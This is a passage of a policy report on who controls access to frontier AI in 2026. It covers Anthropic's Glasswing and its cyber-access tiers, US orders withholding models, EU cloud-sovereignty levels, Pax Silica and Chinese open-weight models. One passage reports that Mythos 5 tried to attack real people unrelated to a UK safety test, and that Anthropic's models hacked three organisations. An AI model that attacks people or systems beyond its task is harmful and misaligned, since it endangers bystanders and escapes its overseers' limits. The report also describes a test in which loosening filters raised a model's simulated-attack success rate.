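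Even so, buyers have few alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Bresnick, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and that unpredictable American policy makes the problem worse.

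In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the result "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed its own companies down.

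## Access tiers and usage rules set by the developers themselves

Anthropic had spent two months deciding which organisations could use a Mythos model before the June order barred foreigners from Mythos 5. No law required it to hold the models back, although the American government soon had a part in many of its choices. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can choose its customers, give each of them different permissions and monitor what they do, all without an order from Washington.

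### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the model the same way, so Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain widely used software, to let them fix flaws before other developers had similar models.

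All eleven launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these newcomers, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

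Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Countries with no partners also benefited, because their hospitals and banks run some of the same software. But a tax office that wrote its own software could not use Mythos to check it unless Anthropic gave the office access.

Anthropic's confidentiality terms also restricted what partners could tell others. The company loosened them in May, amid pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). The new terms let partners share findings with outside security teams, regulators and the public.

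### Three levels of access

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Its publicly available models have filters that block most cyber-security work, because they cannot reliably tell a defender from an attacker. The programme relaxes these filters for customers whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

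| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Testing firms, and company or government teams that simulate attacks | Teams with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids and interbank payments |
| What the model will help with | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | The same, plus building attack tools and carrying out authorised attacks | The same, plus authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
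| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews applications | Anthropic, usually within two days | Anthropic, in two weeks or more | Anthropic, together with the US government |

Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication, and the two higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

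In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic measured the effect of these permissions by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each. Outside the programme, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same throughout, so the supplier's permission alone raised its success rate from zero to 68 per cent. The test is a poor measure of how useful Defense Access is to a defender, because that level is not meant to allow full attacks.

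Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they already had an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models. By default, its staff can review requests that the automated filters flag. The retained data could be very sensitive. If an electricity company tests its own grid, for example, Anthropic may hold a record of the grid's weak points, which American authorities might be able to demand under the CLOUD Act. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which should reduce this risk.

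An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed factors that might lead the company to reject an organisation: the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria allow Anthropic to treat countries differently without publishing a ranking like the one in the Diffusion Rule. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the page mentions no independent appeal.

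Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. A foreign grid operator applying now must satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic. Anthropic does not say that the officials have a veto, but after June it would take a considerable risk by overruling them.

### Two public bodies that wanted Mythos

The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered access in late May after EU lobbying, and the two sides then argued over its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). One unsettled question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, the Lithuanian site Diena.lt reported in *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The June order complicated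 the talks because, even after it ended, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. ENISA did not get access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it did not depend on Anthropic alone.

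Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, and it was still testing Mythos 5 in July. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave the model to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The previous week, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

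Anthropic did not explain its decision. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

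Whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it does, but dates the request to September, and Anthropic had launched the model on 1 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to other models that the two companies released on 22 September. Officials may have made an earlier request, or Anthropic may have anticipated what they wanted. If the policy covered every new model, the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra is hard to explain, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

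On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had failed to win an exemption from the formal order in June. Officials can withdraw an informal request more easily because they have no regulation to amend. Such a request is also harder to challenge, since a court has no order to review and the company can present the decision as its own.

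### Bans by country and by owner

The developers' restrictions on China are older and simpler. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT there, but Chinese developers were building products on its models through its programming interface. In June 2024 it told them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Alibaba, Zhipu AI and other Chinese companies quickly offered free credits and help with switching to their models. The block did not end Chinese access to OpenAI's models, because Microsoft kept selling them to eligible Chinese businesses through its own cloud.

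A block based on location also does not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where Anthropic does not sell its products. American chip controls had taken account of Chinese parent companies since 2023, but no law required Anthropic to apply a similar test to its models.

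Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies might use its models to improve those of Chinese rivals. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Neither ban gives the company much leverage in the strict sense. A customer that has lost access, with no conditions for getting it back, has no reason to change its behaviour. Losing access also gives it a reason to find another supplier, and in 2024 Chinese suppliers were competing for OpenAI's former customers within days.

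### What governments may do with the models

Developers also decide how the governments they serve may use a model. Anthropic's general policy forbids using Claude to develop weapons or to carry out many kinds of surveillance. Since 2024, the company has been willing to write different restrictions into contracts with selected government agencies, to fit their duties and legal powers. It has used this flexibility, for example, to permit foreign intelligence analysis.

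OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy still forbids developing or using weapons, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work. Both companies therefore have published rules for everyone and negotiated rules for some governments. A ministry cannot tell from the published policies alone what either company has allowed another country's army to do.

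Some of the limits also protect Americans alone. In their dealings with the Pentagon, both companies objected to mass surveillance of people in the United States. The same contracts could allow American agencies to use the models to analyse foreigners' communications, including those of people whose own governments buy from the same supplier. A company can choose to extend such a limit to foreigners, as Microsoft did when it cut off an Israeli unit.

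OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, is a conditional offer rather than a ban. OpenAI offered governments local data centres and a locally adapted ChatGPT, and in return asked them to invest in its Stargate data-centre project, and so in American leadership in AI. It also said it would coordinate the programme with the US government.

Each government negotiates its own agreement with OpenAI, much as the peripheries do in Nexon and Wright's model of empire. A rich country can offer money and electricity, while a poorer one may have little to offer except users. But unlike the East India Company's allies, who had promised not to, the partners are free to talk to one another and to buy from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's leverage over a partner will therefore depend mostly on how hard it becomes to move public services to another model.

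### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the government refused any restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes as effectively blacklisting it.

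As the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. The contract allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said the terms also ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it a customer but did not deny the military an advanced model.

However, the substitute did not meet every need. By late April the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies work around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* lists the Pentagon itself among Glasswing's participants in May. According to GovCon Wire, parts of the National Security Agency also had access to Mythos through Glasswing until the Commerce Department's June order ended it.

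The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

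Foreign governments could make the same argument with more force. If a supplier's continuing influence over a model is a danger to the Pentagon, which can regulate the supplier and drive away its customers, it is a greater danger to a foreign ministry that can do neither. The ministry would usually have to accept the supplier's terms or buy elsewhere, whereas the US government was able to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

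### Safety, profit and politics

A customer needs to know why a supplier has restricted access, because the reason determines what might restore it. Tighter security could address a safety concern, and a larger contract could address a commercial one, but neither would help much if the US government was the real obstacle.

Political pressure is the easiest motive to identify because it leaves a record of requests and dates. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June at the Trump administration's request, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House still calls such cooperation voluntary.

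The evidence on Mythos 5.1 also points towards politics, though less firmly. Safety could be a reason for keeping the model from the British institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during one of the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. But Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI trusted the institute with its most powerful model weeks later. Admitting American organisations while excluding an experienced British tester looks more like a response to Washington than a judgement about who could handle the model safely.

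Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any government order, gave away much of the early use and could point to thousands of serious flaws, which is consistent with a real fear of misuse. Yet vetting customers also lets a company sell a model that it might not dare to sell openly. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes selective access as a way to serve both purposes. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks to banks' checks on their customers, and cannot tell whether the company is worried about harm or about liability for it. The October expansion fits either motive, since it brought the model to more defenders and more paying customers.

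Decisions that cost a company money are somewhat better evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave up revenue when it excluded Chinese-owned companies and again when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so immediate profit explains neither decision. The ownership rule could still have served Anthropic's longer-term commercial interests by making it harder for Chinese developers to learn from Claude, and it matched US policy at the time. The 2026 refusal put Anthropic at odds with the US government, so political convenience is an unlikely motive, although refusing may have won the company some customers who share its objections.

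## The European Union between American access and Chinese open models

The European Union is a much bigger customer than Malaysia or Britain, but its cyber-security agency waited months for access to one American model. Three non-EU providers also hold over 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

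The EU has some options that smaller customers lack. It can set conditions for companies that sell to its public sector, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands. Like anyone else, the EU can download Chinese models.

### Grading clouds by who controls them

The European Commission first designed a sovereignty scale for its own cloud purchases. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sorts cloud services into five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEALs).

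| Level | Does EU law apply? | Who controls the service? |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No | Non-EU parties alone |
| SEAL-1 | Formally, but it is hard to enforce | Non-EU parties alone |
| SEAL-2 | Yes | Non-EU parties indirectly, through important dependencies |
| SEAL-3 | Yes | Mostly EU parties; non-EU control is marginal |
| SEAL-4 | Yes, and no other law does | EU parties alone, with no critical outside dependency |

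Officials apply these levels separately to eight objectives, such as legal exposure, daily operation and the supply chain. Each tender sets a minimum level for every objective, and the Commission rejects bids that miss any of them. It also gives each bid a score out of 100:

Score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The supply chain has a weight of 20. Strategic control (ownership and financing), operations, and technology have 15 each; legal exposure, data and AI, and security have 10 each; and environmental sustainability has 5. A provider that scored zero on legal exposure and full marks on everything else would still score 90. The minimum levels keep such a provider from winning on its other strengths.

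The European Commission's Sovereign Cloud Framework has 48 scoring criteria (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers.

On 3 June the Commission proposed a similar system for public bodies throughout the EU, with four levels that each add to the one before. The main criteria below come from the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

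| Level | Main conditions | Who checks? | Can an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an EU establishment and keeps its infrastructure and customer data there. No foreign law makes it report software flaws to foreign authorities before attackers are known to have used them | The provider itself | Generally yes |
| 2 | Staff work in the EU. Safeguards prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service and compliance with foreign sanctions that EU law does not accept | An independent auditor | Only if its safeguards satisfy the auditor |
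| 3 | No foreign party controls the provider, and its staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission has approved its home country |
| 4 | No foreign party controls the development of the software either | An independent auditor | No |

Member states would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as energy, health and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need level 1. On the Commission's working assumptions, about 70 per cent of existing public-sector workloads would need level 1, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that the Commission expects only 1 per cent of public services to need level 4. That leaves a little under 30 per cent for levels 2 and 3.

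Much therefore depends on how auditors interpret level 2. An American-owned provider would have to show that neither its parent company nor the American government could interrupt its service. Amazon's separate European subsidiaries would be an obvious test case. If auditors accept this structure, American companies could keep most of their public-sector customers.

The proposal also covers hardware only lightly. The criteria for the four levels exclude it, so a cloud could reach level 4 while running entirely on Nvidia chips, whose replacements might need an American export licence. The older framework, by contrast, counts processors and gives the most weight to the supply chain. The Commission had a practical reason to exclude hardware, since Europe makes too few advanced chips for a level 4 that included them to be usable. But a level 4 service would protect a government against the sudden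 closure of its account and leave it exposed to a chip shortage.

None of this is law yet. On 11 November, two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on the proposal. They warned of "label shopping" and asked for common standards and accredited auditors, so that a sovereign label would mean the same thing in every member state. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date for a committee vote and April for a vote of the full Parliament. The Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

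Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) predicts that the proposal would preserve the status quo. The 70 per cent estimate supports that prediction for routine services. The proposal also lets public bodies buy an unrecognised service if they cannot find an adequate alternative or if compliance would cost too much.

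Under these levels, governments must decide where independence is worth paying for. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, calls the levels a price list and contrasts them with Malaysia's policy of hosting both Amazon and Alibaba. Malaysia keeps an alternative if either the United States or China threatens it, but exposes data to the laws of both. The EU would shield its sensitive data from both, but would face higher costs and, for a time, less capable services.

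### What the EU got from Pax Silica

On the day the Commission proposed the Act, member states' representatives were also due to approve joining Pax Silica, an American-led coalition. The United States launched it in late 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from mines and refineries to chip factories and data centres. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, India and Britain.

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining Pax Silica, while France and several other countries wanted clarifications, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. They asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to control exports and screen foreign investment. Some governments also feared that Washington would try to divide them, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports. Several governments had already begun to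 move ahead on their own.

On 23 June in Washington, Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, signed a declaration for the EU on joining the American Pax Silica initiative, eleven days after the order that shut down Anthropic's models. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed separately the same day.

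The declaration is not binding, and the Commission recorded that joining it would not affect the EU's right to regulate or its export control rules. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines.

The Commission held that a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed the EU access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. Reiners writes that Viola mainly asked for guaranteed access to chips and models, and went home without even an informal promise. Signatories to the *Pax Silica Declaration* undertake only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". Under the trade agreement, the EU was to buy at least $40 billion worth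 of American AI chips.

Supporters of joining Pax Silica argue that the EU cannot make enough advanced chips alone and can better influence the coalition's rules from inside. Critics reply that the EU has tied itself to technology and export rules that Washington designs. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* recalls that France had called the pact colonisation, and *«Pax Silica»*, in the newsletter swissvox, says the pact makes the EU a technological protectorate. The EU is not a protectorate in the legal sense, because it kept its independent foreign policy and received no promise of supply.

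Reiners thinks Washington needs European support to break China's hold on critical minerals, so the EU may have a better chance of winning guarantees later. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported a new disagreement within the coalition.

### Three American positions on sovereignty

American officials have given partners conflicting advice about how much control over AI they should seek. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes three positions within the Trump administration.

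Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments in February that they could have sovereign AI by buying American technology. He said they would keep infrastructure, data and models within their borders and under their control while their national companies developed alternatives. American exporters could include a partner's leading AI companies in the packages they sold. Kratsios considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic but accepts the wish for control as legitimate.

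Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, rejects much of that wish. On the day the EU signed, he called digital sovereignty a trap. He argues that countries which try to own their computing, data and models will spend heavily to reproduce last year's technology. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity", as quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He would rather they pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to invent within a trusted coalition.

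The Commerce Department published no theory, but its June order showed that it could withdraw a model from every foreign user, whatever the other two departments had told partners. Neither Kratsios nor Helberg explained what would prevent another such order.

Helberg's warning about cost is a strong argument against building a European copy of every American product, but a much weaker one against building a backup. A backup would reduce American leverage if it kept essential services running well enough that the EU could refuse a demand, even if it did not match the best American model.

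According to the newsletter consensusdrift, the missing element is an assurance that access will survive elections and policy changes. consensusdrift accepts that the United States could not promise to supply a country that became an adversary. Any assurance would therefore need exceptions, and its value would depend on who decided when they applied.

### What the EU could withhold

ASML's machines are the EU's most obvious counter-leverage. Without new ones, TSMC and its competitors would eventually have trouble expanding. Factories also rely on ASML for parts and servicing, so halting those too would hurt chipmakers sooner.

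Even so, stopping ASML's exports would be a poor answer to a sudden loss of model access. Washington can shut down a hosted model within hours, whereas a ban on new machines takes months or years to reduce the supply of chips. The ban would also first hit Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers, whose chips European buyers need. The threat is more believable as a response to a broad and lasting American refusal to sell chips, because the EU would then have less to lose.

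The EU does not fully control ASML either. The Dutch government licenses its exports, and the company uses American components, which may give Washington some legal control over its machines. According to swissvox, American senators have also introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allies' controls on chip-making equipment with American ones. The informal assurance that France obtained is useful to the EU, but a later American law could override it.

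Public contracts are easier to use as leverage. Under Article 18 of the proposed Act, the Commission could let companies from an approved country compete for contracts at level 3. To be approved, a country must not have laws that can force a provider to disrupt its service, or measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. It must also open its own public cloud contracts to European companies. The EU would therefore be offering market access in return for changes in foreign law.

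The United States does not meet these conditions now. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach". Washington is unlikely to give up powers over data, sanctions and exports in exchange for a minority of Europe's public cloud contracts. American cloud companies would still have reason to lobby for a compromise, and some may move more control to European partners to qualify on their own. Read literally, the conditions could also exclude close partners such as Britain if their sanctions differed from the EU's.

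Regulation lets the EU impose costs on American cloud providers without losing their services. In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Two of them concern whether particular providers should face stricter rules. The EU can more credibly threaten to regulate Amazon or Microsoft than to expel them, because regulated companies would keep serving European customers. But the European Parliamentary Research Service describes growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules, so using regulation in a dispute over access could widen the dispute.

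Reiners notes that the EU and Canada, which are in the same position, are also seeking to strengthen their joint bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Such ties between dependent states form the rim that Nexon and Wright's ideal empire lacks.

### Chinese models as a substitute

For most ordinary tasks, the best downloadable models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a larger gap in cyber-security. Both estimates leave out stronger models that American companies have not released.

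The larger gap matters most to cyber-defence agencies, because an attacker might be using the newer model. The alternative to American models is therefore weakest in cyber defence, where American suppliers restrict access most.

Chinese developers have benefited from doubts about American supply. Days after the June order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model close to the frontier, and the company's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites an analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That figure shows how attractive the models are, but it does not measure how independent their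 users have become, because a company that reaches a Chinese model through someone else's servers can still lose access.

Running a downloaded copy changes some dependencies and leaves others in place.

| Possible problem | Does downloading solve it? |
|---|---|
| The developer or its government withdraws the model | Yes, for the version already downloaded |
| A foreign company sees the user's data | Yes, if the user runs the model on computers it controls |
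| The data-centre operator closes the account | No, if the model runs on a foreign company's cloud |
| New chips need an American licence | No |
| The next version never arrives | No, though users can adapt the old version themselves |
| The model has political bias, hidden flaws or unwanted refusals | Only in part: users can test and retrain it, but may not find every problem |

Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* argues that cheap, adaptable technology under local control may outlast better technology that comes with conditions. For example, researchers in Montreal further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 20 African languages. But the paper also warns against relying on a foreign model for political judgement. A company that asks a Chinese model to assess its exposure to China may get a slanted answer, even if the model runs on the company's own servers. The same problem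 arises when a government uses an American model to assess the risk of American sanctions.

European law could limit this option too. At levels 2 to 4, the proposed Act would require cloud providers to show that open-source software has no remote feature that could be used to tamper with a service. Level 4 would also require that no foreign company control a software component's development. If auditors treated an AI model as such a component, a Chinese model might fail to meet level 4 even though its developer could not switch it off.

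An American open-weight model would avoid some of the security concerns about China while offering the same protection against withdrawal. Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open model released in September 2025, comes from neither country. The proposed Act would also give European projects public computing time to build frontier models. A government could therefore keep an older American or European model for sensitive work and use a Chinese one where performance or price matters more.

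### China's draft export controls

The supply of Chinese models depends on Beijing as well as on the developers. In July, reports emerged that China was considering controls on its most advanced models. In response, Jamison (2026) argued in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that China seemed to be choosing to guard its technology instead of spreading it.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published draft export rules for 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent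 misuse.

The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to install a restricted model in a Frankfurt data centre, but not to let customers in Frankfurt use the same model on its servers in China. This would hinder a European government that wanted independence, because with hosted access the supplier holds the government's data and can cut off the service.

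The rules are still a draft, but until the final list comes into force, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Future releases are less certain than copies already downloaded, because officials could still delay or refuse a release under simplified licensing. China has a good reason not to do so often, since open releases attract foreign users unsettled by American restrictions.

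### Whether to fear a "kill switch"

Reiners considers European fears of an American "kill switch" overblown. He too sees the June order as an improvised response to a security concern. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. He also worries that the fear will push Europeans towards Chinese models just as the EU has begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology seriously.

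Others put more weight on what the order revealed. Kerry argues that Washington needs a more coherent and transparent policy if it wants foreigners to trust American AI (*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members of the European Parliament behind the November draft report, warned that critical European systems run on technology that "someone else can switch off".

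Reiners is probably right that a deliberate cut-off of the whole EU is unlikely. American companies would lose a huge market, and all their other customers would have a reason to leave. But preparing for a cut-off can still be worthwhile. In the invented example at the start of this report, preparations that shortened the wait for a substitute from three years to nine months reduced the loss from a cut-off by $2.7 billion. If those preparations cost $100 million, they would be worth the money once the chance of a cut-off exceeded about 4 per cent. They would also help the EU resist threats that Washington never carried out.

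The same reasoning does not justify replacing every American service. A backup prevents a much larger loss when it protects a hospital's records or a power grid than when it protects a museum's website. The proposed Act broadly follows this logic by reserving its stricter levels for activities that affect public order.

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its technology, so he agrees on part of the remedy with those who take the fear more seriously. They may find it harder to agree on what counts as a guarantee. One administration could break a promise made by the last, whereas Article 18 requires that no law be able to force a provider to cut off its customers.

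## Arranging the cases in tiers of control

Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia all depend on American AI, but the US government demands different things of each. Several writers have tried to rank such countries, and most of their rankings measure what a country has, such as chips, researchers or its own models. A ranking of control has to measure what a supplier can make a country do or stop it from doing, so a country can do well on one kind of ranking and badly on the other.

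### Vassals and wagers

In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, predicted that some countries would have to become "a vassal state to the U.S. or China". He expected such a country to give a superpower its data and obedience in return for help feeding its poor. In a related interview, reported in Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*, Lee said that people in countries without their own Google or Tencent would become "data points" for the countries whose software they used.

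Lee sorted countries by whether they had large technology companies. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, replied that many more countries were competing. In the Global AI Index, which ranks countries by AI investment, innovation and implementation, Singapore, Britain and Canada came next after the United States and China. India ranked 14th overall and second for talent, but its infrastructure, ranked 59th, held it back. Chavez conceded that the United States and China together produced about half of the significant AI research, while the next country usually produced 5 to 7 per cent, and that many poorer countries could still end up as vassals.

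These figures are fair evidence against the claim that only two countries can compete, but weak evidence about control. Despite Britain's place in the top five, its users lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, along with everyone else.

People still use the word "vassal", but not always for the same thing. Just Security applies it to countries that passively accept essential systems on terms they cannot control. Chatham House calls the UAE dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to bargain for good terms. Neither offers a test that two people could apply separately and expect to get the same answer.

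*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses the term more narrowly. Its "Vassal's Wager" is the strategy of a middle power that allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its patron wins a race to superintelligence, AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. The strategy succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of the AI, avoids a devastating war with its rivals and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. To take an invented figure, if each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the ally's chance of a good outcome would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

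The wager is a forecast that assumes AI will come to automate AI research and no international agreement will stop the race. If progress levels off before then, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats the future as much harder to predict. The wager therefore cannot be used to rank today's relationships, but it does describe an extreme that none of the present cases comes near, in which the ally has no recourse against its patron.

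### What the indexes count

Some orderings have only two classes. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes an "N‑2 problem", in which two of the world's N states can try to control every layer of AI and all the others depend on them. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, also separates the United States and China from the rest, but argues that the rest are in a different contest, not ranked lower in the same one. Späth's reason is that they can get AI that is good enough without building the leading models, so their choice is between forms of "managed dependency". This is a good objection to ranking countries by their models, but a weaker one to ranking them by control, since a supplier may be able to cut off a country whether or not it wanted to build a leading model.

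Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three classes based on their census of cloud data centres. As *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the scheme, countries in the "Compute North" host enough hardware to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI hardware. The scheme classifies countries by the hardware located in them, regardless of who operates it.

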